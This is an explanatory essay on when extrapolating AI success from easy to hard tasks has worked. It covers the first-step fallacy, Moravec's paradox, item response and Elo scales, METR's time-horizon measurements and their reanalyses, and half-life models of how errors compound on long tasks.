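# When extrapolating AI success from easy tasks to hard ones has held up and when it has failed

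## The argument from easy tasks to hard ones

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often extrapolate from easy tasks to hard ones. A program plays passable chess, translates simple sentences or writes short pieces of code, and each version does a little better than the last. Observers conclude that later versions will play championship chess, translate books and complete large software projects. Researchers have reasoned this way since the 1950s. Steady improvement of the original method was enough for some hard tasks, but others took decades longer than expected or were solved only after researchers changed the method. People now use the same inference to forecast automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers with little or no human help.

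Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. AI systems already succeed at the easy tasks in some field.
2. Easy and hard tasks in that field lie on one scale of difficulty.
3. AI systems will keep improving.

Therefore AI systems will in time do the hard tasks as well.

The argument depends most on its second premise, the continuum assumption that easy and hard tasks differ only in degree, so progress on the easy ones will carry over to the hard ones. Test scores can establish the first premise, and steady investment makes the third reasonably likely. But rising scores on easy tasks are evidence about hard tasks only if both require the same abilities. If they don't, there is a threshold of difficulty past which the method or trend that worked on easier tasks stops working.

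The conclusion also combines three predictions: that a machine will do the hard task at all, that it will do so by a certain date, and that an improved version of the present method will be enough. The evidence can be good for one and poor for the others. A government that wants to prepare for lost jobs cares mostly about the date, whereas a company deciding what to build has to get the method right.

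Most current forecasts concern language models. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and a model that predicts well enough can also answer questions, translate and write programs. An agent is a language model that has tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and works through a task in many steps. Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Eventually the best systems may score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. This is called saturation, and it makes scores level off even if the technology has not reached a limit. Some forecasters therefore measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which has no built-in maximum.

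How developers train a system also matters. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as writing a program that comes with tests, writing a formal proof or playing chess. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggested in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that the lack of such checks may be what limits AI in legal argument, since no system can write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which of them are good. AI may therefore succeed at one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

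### The first-step fallacy

The classic objection to extrapolating from easy tasks to hard ones comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who worked on machine translation in the 1950s. People who see a computer do a task badly expect that patience and some engineering will make it do the task correctly. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the fallacy of the first step. As Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts, he held that the step from not doing a task at all to doing it badly is usually much smaller than the step from doing it badly to doing it correctly.

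Bar-Hillel's example, in a talk of October 1967, was that six or seven good opening moves in chess do not show that a program can play the rest of the game. The day before, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had told the same audience that a chess program by Richard Greenblatt already played like a talented person with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded in his talk that he seemed to be wrong. Later he went to MIT and played the program himself. It answered by the book through the opening, taking a second or so per move. On the tenth move Bar-Hillel, fed up, made a move that experts would not have recommended. The program ran for a minute and a half and then made a blunder that lost the game. Although the opening and the middle game look like one activity to a spectator, this program apparently played the first by recalling known positions and had to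 work out new ones in the second. A single game is weak evidence of a program's strength, but this one clearly illustrates how a program can fail at the point where the task changes.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term and made the charge more severe. Bar-Hillel's complaint was about distance, but Dreyfus doubted that the first stretch led in the right direction at all. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes a definition of the fallacy as the belief that AI researchers have, since their first programs, been moving along "a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a trivial improvement brings them closer. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) added that such thinking assumes from the start that the last step will succeed, and that a person climbing a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky. His brother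 Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer, made the now-familiar comparison to claiming that a monkey that climbs a tree has begun the journey to the moon.

Height above the ground is a valid measure of progress toward the moon, though. The monkey gains height with every branch and stops only because the tree ends. People did reach the moon, but in rockets, which owe nothing to climbing. The analogy therefore counts against predicting that the same method will reach the goal, and against any date extrapolated from the monkey's rate of ascent, but it leaves open whether someone will get there.

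Mitchell raised a version of this objection in the first of four fallacies she identified in AI forecasting, the belief that narrow intelligence (skill at one kind of task) lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson system and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. Mitchell, following Dreyfus, argued that they had overlooked the obstacle of common sense, meaning basic knowledge of space, time, cause and other agents, and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations. Her best example is the expert systems of the 1980s, which used rules that human experts wrote down for a field. These systems often failed in new situations because the experts had relied on background knowledge that the rules didn't include.

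Mitchell also describes a case in which success on easy problems did eventually extend to hard ones. The neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s, programs that learn from data through layers of simple connected units, handled simple problems but did not scale up to complex ones. They began to scale around 2010, once researchers had huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods, and by Mitchell's account they powered all the major AI advances of the following decade. A sceptic in 1990 could have wrongly dismissed their early success as no progress towards solving harder problems.

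The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Mitchell within days, in a forum thread by Eevee🔹 (2021) on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Ngo agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But Ngo thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could learn a new task from a handful of examples in its input, an ability called few-shot learning. Unlike Deep Blue, which improved only at chess, a model that learns new tasks from examples can carry its gains into many fields at once, which is much closer to what the continuum assumption requires.

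*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, also from 2021, adds that even narrow results generalize to some extent, since the techniques used to master board games soon worked on other search problems. It accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, because frontier research tends to be closely tailored to particular tasks. How far a given method generalizes therefore has to be checked field by field.

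### Moravec's paradox

The continuum assumption needs a scale of difficulty, and the obvious one, how hard people find a task, is a poor predictor of how hard it is for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, yet lack the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Ege Erdil (2024) gives two examples in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, but computers could do it in the 1950s. Software took until the 2010s to match people at drawing a box around every cat in a photograph, which people find easy.

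Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution, since natural selection has worked on perception and movement for a billion years and on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. Erdil adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must also have greatly helped survival and reproduction. He says the paradox surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than the average, and heavy selection leaves little variation between individuals. So they rate muscle control as easy and chess as hard. Erdil concluded that software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, should be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

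Narayanan rejects the paradox, arguing that nobody has ever tested it. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are either easy for people and hard for machines (playing soccer) or hard for people and easy for machines (searching the web). They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out those tasks produces a strong negative correlation whatever the full plot looks like. This seems right as a criticism of the aphorism, but it weakens Erdil's version less, because he ranks particular jobs and events can confirm or refute that ranking whether or not there is a correlation across all possible tasks.

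Ngo also drew from Moravec the lesson that if chess and Go turned out to be easy, mathematics and physics might be too. Bill Benzon objected in the same thread that chess and Go are finite games on a small board, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. Narayanan relies on a similar distinction between closed and open domains. The distinction is less clear in mathematics, which is open-ended but can produce proofs that a computer can check line by line.

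### Limits declared too early

Critics of extrapolation make the opposite error when they declare a barrier that machines later pass. Bar-Hillel, who named the first-step fallacy, may have made this error. Bar-Hillel (1960) called fully automatic high-quality translation a dream that would not come true in the foreseeable future. Six decades later, Mitchell listed translating sentences between hundreds of languages among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines. Bar-Hillel may still have been right, because "foreseeable" sets no definite time limit, which is a reason to ask for dates in such predictions.

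Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, sorted intelligent activity into four types and argued that programmers could capture only two of them. He held that significant progress on the other two would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed the whole argument, particularly the idea that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Neural networks have since made it harder to say whether Dreyfus was right. They run on digital computers, so he was wrong that progress required different hardware. But they learn from data instead of following the hand-written rules that he mainly attacked.

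Dreyfus recognised that a run of disappointments proves little by itself. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he criticised a sceptic who had predicted future failures from past ones and recommended that Britain stop funding AI research. Dreyfus pointed out that better search methods might soon prove such a forecast wrong, unless the sceptic could explain why the failures had occurred where they did.

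The limit disappeared in computer vision, which people used to cite in support of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) running on graphics chips sharply improved accuracy at recognising objects. Narayanan notes that the scientific ideas had largely been in place since the 1980s, before Moravec published his book.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, traces many such mistakes to forecasters' habit of imagining future machines as better versions of current ones. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers would do well wherever programmers could spell out rules, but deep learning then produced capable systems whose inner computations nobody understood. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do that didn't include question answering,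 image generation, programming or mathematics. Mitchell criticizes Ng for the opposite mistake, arguing that he vastly underestimated the complexity of perception in his rule of thumb from that year, that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Erdil finds the same habit in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the share of tasks that language models could affect at the time and left out those that later systems might learn to do.

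Erdil still thinks that extrapolating trends is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. For tasks that AI cannot do at all, there is hardly any trend to extend, so the forecaster has to reason from a task's inherent difficulty, meaning how much computation and data it needs and how hard it is to get feedback on it.

Erdil's own calculation starts from the brain, since whatever a brain does must be possible with a brain's resources. He estimates that a brain needs about 10^15 operations per second to run, 10^24 operations to train over thirty years, and the data a person takes in over a lifetime. AI developers can already match these resources on most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found with much less than 10^45 operations. Suppose the computation needed to find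 such an algorithm is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between what researchers have already spent, at most about 10^30, and 10^45. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it crosses three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten, which gives a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for doubt about the model, then argues that the true probability of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly above 10 percent, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

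The calculation depends mostly on the assumption of equal likelihood, which has little support besides ignorance. It is a weak guide to when a machine will do a task. It is a better guide to whether one could do it at all, because for any task that people do with their brains, it gives a reason to expect that some machine could do it too. Trends can be used to estimate dates, but they give no information about tasks on which no system has made any progress.

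### How to judge the cases

Chess, translation and driving differ so much that judgments about them mean little without a common test. The test below judges each of the three predictions separately, using the standard, the trend and the method as people described them before anyone knew the result.

| Prediction | The inference holds if | The inference fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | a system does the hard task to the standard set beforehand | systems keep improving on the easy tasks while the hard one stays out of reach |
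| Date | the result comes near the date that the earlier trend implied | the result comes much later or much earlier |
| Method | the method that worked on the easy tasks, with refinements or more computing power and data, does the hard one | the hard task yields only to a different method |

A ten-year forecast has held on dates if it comes true in twelve years, and failed if it comes true in two or forty. Failure on outcome is always provisional, since a machine may do next year a task that none can do today. Whether a forecast held on method depends on whether the method that succeeded is the same one that produced the trend. Someone extrapolating from hand-written rules in 1988 would have to count deep learning as a different method, while someone extrapolating from that year's neural networks could call it the same method on faster chips.

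Evidence about the hard task also has to come from the task itself, and a benchmark named after it may test much less. Mitchell cites the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and similar collections, on which the best systems had overtaken the human scores by 2021. Headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. But the human scores typically came from paid online workers, and on many of these benchmarks a system could reach correct answers through statistical shortcuts, without the skill the benchmark was named for.

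The same test applies when a critic names a threshold that AI will not pass. The claim fails when a system passes the threshold, but if the critic's claim was about a particular method, the system must be built on that method. Sceptics should therefore give dates and methods, just as optimists should. In the thread on Mitchell's paper, a participant called lukeprog complained that sceptics such as Mitchell made no quantified predictions, so nobody could tell whether they were more pessimistic than the forecasters who did. Carl Shulman replied that Mitchell had occasionally spoken of a century or more.

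## How difficulty is placed on a single scale

People are poor judges of which tasks are hard for machines, so researchers often build a difficulty scale from results. A task counts as hard if only the strongest systems succeed at it, and a system counts as strong if it succeeds at hard tasks. Exam designers and chess organisations have used the same idea for decades, with nearly the same formula, although it looks circular.

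### Item response theory and Elo ratings

A school can't compare two pupils who sat different exams by counting correct answers, because one exam may have been easier. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, solves this by estimating the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the same table of right and wrong answers. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

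P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. If a is 1, one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent and two more raise it to 88 percent. If a is 2, a single unit is enough for 88 percent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most probable.

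Whoever builds the scale has to choose its zero and its unit. The probability depends on θ and b only through their difference, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged.

Elo ratings, which measure playing strength in chess, follow the same pattern. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, the expected score of player A against player B is

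E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the item response formula with A's rating as the ability, B's rating as the difficulty and a fixed at ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058. An exam question is in effect an opponent that the test-taker beats by answering correctly. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91 percent, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Item response models that likewise use one value of a throughout are called Rasch models.

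Both formulas describe each player or test-taker with a single number. Software can produce such numbers from almost any table of results, even if the tasks require unrelated skills, so the existence of a scale is not evidence for the continuum assumption. The evidence has to come from how well the scale predicts results not used to build it.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its scale on the time a skilled person needs for a task, because people can't tell from an ability score of 1.3 what a system can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

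The 170 tasks come mostly from software engineering and machine learning, and each has an automatic scorer. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to get a thirtyfold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

Skilled professionals then completed more than 800 timed attempts, covering most of the tasks and taking 2,529 hours in total. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated the human time themselves.

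Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. Finally, for each system, METR fitted a curve that relates success to human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in this form:

logit p = α − β·log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With t in minutes, α is the system's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50 percent, the log-odds are zero, so log2(t) = α/β and the 50 percent time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

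Suppose α is 3 and β is 0.5. Then α/β is 6, and the 50 percent horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. For the 80 percent horizon the odds must be four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39. That gives log2(t) = (3 − 1.39)/0.5, or about 3.2, and a horizon of about 9 minutes. The same curve predicts success at every other length:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95% |
| 8 minutes | 82% |
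| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 512 minutes (about 8.5 hours) | 18% |

METR's curve uses the same item response formula, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Item response theory can rate a task only after test-takers have tried it, but METR bases difficulty on how long people take, so it can rate a task that no AI system has yet completed. This makes the method attractive for forecasting, since a forecaster can place next year's tasks on the scale. However, the method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. With a standard item response model, this would have to be established from the test results.

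The exact shape of the curve matters little for the trend but more for individual figures. In the comments on shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025), one reader pointed out that many other curves also fit the results and still show horizons growing exponentially. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explained that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. A system that improves only on very long tasks therefore gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80 percent horizon even though it hasn't become worse at any task. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure had cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones.

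### Testing the link between human time and AI difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They used METR's later data, on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and replaced the straight line in log2(t) with a flexible curve, shared by all the systems, that could flatten or steepen but never fall. Their fuller model also let individual tasks, and groups of related tasks, be harder or easier than the curve predicted.

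The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, how long a task takes a person does little to predict whether an AI system will complete it. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend did not just fit noise, Nguyen and Fithian grouped the tasks into 79 families and repeatedly predicted results on families they had left out of the fitting. Both of their models scored better on average than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. The gains came mostly from systems of GPT-4's era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points. The flat stretch may also be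 partly due to the tasks METR chose at those lengths.

Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each system an ability score without converting anything into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be good measures of overall ability on this set of tasks but less good measures of the length of task a system can handle, which is what they are named for.

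Nguyen and Fithian also warn against extrapolating beyond the tasks measured. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours of human time, and there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same relationship. The curve could flatten again, in which case horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement. It could also steepen, making systems that kept improving at their old rate appear to stall. A steep enough stretch would be a threshold in the sense used here, and data from shorter tasks would not reveal it.

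A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined how errors in the human times affect the results. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or a guess. Accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation, but it changed the horizons much more. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, presumably because people who give up would mostly have been slow. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

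It makes sense that the doubling time is steadier, because if METR's professionals had all taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would double but the time between doublings would stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler raises one such possibility that the public data cannot rule out, which is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the rest, and because recent systems are the ones that complete them, true growth would be faster than it looks.

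The scale is weakest for long tasks, where forecasters most want to use it. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its January update, but that is still few. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. She reports an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a system completes nearly every task in the collection, the data can hardly show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50 percent. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned that measurement was becoming more difficult.

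### Scales built from AI results

Timing people is slow and expensive, and two other projects start from AI results instead. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-parameter item response model to several benchmarks at once, estimating each task's difficulty from which AI systems succeeded at it. It then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's tasks with METR's timings of people. Difficulty accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

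With this conversion, Liu and colleagues could predict how long people would need for tasks that METR had never timed. They tested the predictions on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition challenges with recorded times for the first team to solve each one. About 92 percent of the predictions fell between half and double the recorded time. They also used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs that annotators had sorted into four bands by working time. The predictions matched these bands better than estimates from language models that had read the task descriptions. BRIDGE also gave a doubling time of about six months for the 50 percent horizon, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

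That agreement is less independent than it seems, because BRIDGE takes its conversion from METR's human times and would inherit any error in them. The Cybench test is better evidence because its human times came from elsewhere, but Liu and colleagues had to leave out every challenge that no system had solved. If every system fails a task, the formula fits equally well with any sufficiently high difficulty, so the results can't show whether the task is slightly or far beyond present systems. Difficulty scales built from AI results can therefore order only the tasks that some system has done, although the continuum assumption is mostly about tasks that no system has done.

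The Epoch Capabilities Index works with whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which treats each benchmark as one large exam question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model needs to be tested on every benchmark. If some models were tested on benchmarks X and Y and others on Y and Z, the shared results on Y put all three benchmarks on the same scale. The index can therefore compare systems from different years, even though the tests that challenged early systems are now saturated and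 those systems would have scored zero on recent tests.

Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark of common-sense sentence puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The published index rescales these numbers but uses the same method. Among systems that METR had also measured, capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Each extra unit of capability corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long in the fitted relationship.

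Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a system. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The index also has trouble at the top of the scale, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks. The difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are therefore uncertain and, Ho and colleagues think, probably too high.

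### Does human time capture difficulty?

The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) argues against measuring difficulty in hours. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Besides time, tasks can require muscle, calculation, persuasion or insight. The essay adds that METR's tasks all have precise instructions and automatic scoring. Developers can train a system on tasks like these, but for the most important problems, often nobody knows in advance what a solution would look like. On this view, progress on METR's tasks gives little information about when AI will invent new science, because nothing shows that the two lie on one continuum of skill.

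Readers of the essay replied that METR's case is empirical. Researchers rely on the regular fall in a language model's prediction error as its developers add data and computing power, even though they have no theory of why it is so regular, and time horizons could be useful in the same way. One of the METR paper's authors pointed to its checks against more realistic work. Kwa and colleagues had rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on more and less messy ones. Another reader answered that none of the tasks were very messy.

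These replies hold for software tasks that a computer can score. On those tasks, human time predicts AI success, and messiness seems to lower the line without changing its slope. The link can be much weaker on other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found little correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and another study that found the same across a broad range of paid work.

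The human time for a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real programming tasks from METR's codebase, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours for a capable newcomer, which might be ten or twenty minutes for someone who knows the project.

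One possible remedy is to record several features of each task and test which ones predict AI success. Candidates include the cost of the labour, the value of the result, and how much human help an AI system needs to finish. The most practical may be the combined cost of human and AI labour. Few professionals will now spend weeks on a programming project without AI tools, so unaided human times are becoming hard to collect, but researchers can still add up the cost of a person and their tools. But AI labour keeps getting cheaper, so they would need new tasks and prices for each period. A set of features is also harder to interpret than a single duration, because most people have some idea of what a two-week job involves.

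### Do capability scores do more than rank systems?

Even a scale that puts every system in the right order may not show how far apart they are. A pupil who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who scores four, but isn't 50 percent better. Item response scores have units that come from a formula, but their spacing depends on the S-shaped curve that the formula assumes. A somewhat different curve could fit the same results and space the systems differently. If each benchmark may have a differently shaped curve, the results can show only the order of the systems.

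On the two best-known scales, frontier systems have risen in a roughly straight line (Epoch's index) and exponentially (METR's time horizon), so progress looks steady on one and explosive on the other. Yet Ho and colleagues found a conversion between them in which adding a fixed amount to the index multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so the two charts show almost the same trend. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. If capability were proportional to hours, that one release would, strangely, have added more than the whole previous history of AI. On a logarithmic scale it added a little over one doubling, which sounds more reasonable, but the data don't show that the logarithm is the right measure either.

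The tests can also make progress appear to change pace. METR's scale combines tasks that take a few seconds with a separate collection of longer ones, and Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jump where the two meet. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, constant progress will look like acceleration once systems reach them.

Some differences between scores have a definite meaning. In a Rasch model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, just as 100 more Elo points multiply the odds of winning by the same factor against every opponent. Those odds capture nearly everything a chess rating should measure, because being good at chess mostly means winning games. Success on METR's tasks is only a proxy for being good at software engineering, so the units measure success on the tasks exactly, but not software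 engineering ability itself.

Forecasters don't need a true unit of capability if they have already settled on a trend. To predict when AI systems will complete month-long software tasks half the time, they need only place those tasks on the scale and extend the trend. Relabelling the axis changes the shape of the trend but not the date on which it reaches those tasks. However, forecasters usually choose a trend by looking for an axis on which past progress forms a straight line, and more than one axis may meet that test. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's data and found that they described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

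## How small error rates add up over long tasks

A system can fail at a long task even if every step is easy for it. Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the system completes the task with probability pⁿ. When p is 99 percent, it completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. The continuum assumption is true here by construction, because the hard task is just the easy one repeated, but good results on short tasks would still mislead anyone who didn't account for how errors accumulate.

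### The half-life model

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, but the same reasoning works if we measure a task's length by the time it takes a human. If we divide a task of t minutes into n short pieces, each with a failure probability of λt/n, where λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt), the same formula as for radioactive decay.

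Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, applied this to METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a roughly constant failure rate per minute of human time. Its 50 percent time horizon is then its half-life, and the other horizons follow:

T50 = −ln(0.5)/λ = 0.693/λ

T80 = −ln(0.8)/λ = 0.223/λ

T80/T50 = 0.32

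The 80 percent horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. As a rough check, three stretches of work that each have an 80 percent chance of success have a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of all succeeding. The 99 percent horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50 percent horizon.

Under this model, an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. The model also explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time for 50 and 80 percent horizons, since halving λ doubles both. With a doubling time of seven months, agents would reach 80 percent success on tasks of a given length about a year after reaching 50 percent, and 99 percent about four years after reaching 50 percent.

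Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he did not test the fit formally. He also noticed that people didn't follow the curve. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. A constant error rate would give them 6 percent at 12 hours, but they were still above 20 percent. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the human curve may look different only because it averages people of unequal skill.

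### The gap between 50 and 80 percent horizons

Measured 80 percent horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The 2026 figures below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file.

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
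| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 6.4 h | 1.5 h | 0.23 | 2.1 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12.0 h | 1.2 h | 0.10 | 3.9 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 0.18 | 5.6 h |

The two 2025 rows use METR's original tasks. METR put GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger collection it introduced in January 2026. The individual ratios are also very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

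Some of the gap arises because a few failures at trivial tasks can flatten METR's two-parameter curve. In its March analysis, METR tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, about a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans also lower 80 percent horizons. Correcting for both narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it.

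Ord came to think that the constant rate was wrong after Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution, which gives the probability of success as exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). Here s sets the length scale and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if it is higher. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI system. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave typical k values of 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.32 raised to the power 1/0.6, or 0.15, which is much closer to the measured ratios.

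But the average failure rate can also fall with task length when no individual task has a falling failure rate. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Overall, the agent has a 50 percent horizon of about 97 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. Hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and nearly all the successes at longer lengths are on easy tasks, so the failure rate per minute seems to fall as tasks get longer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

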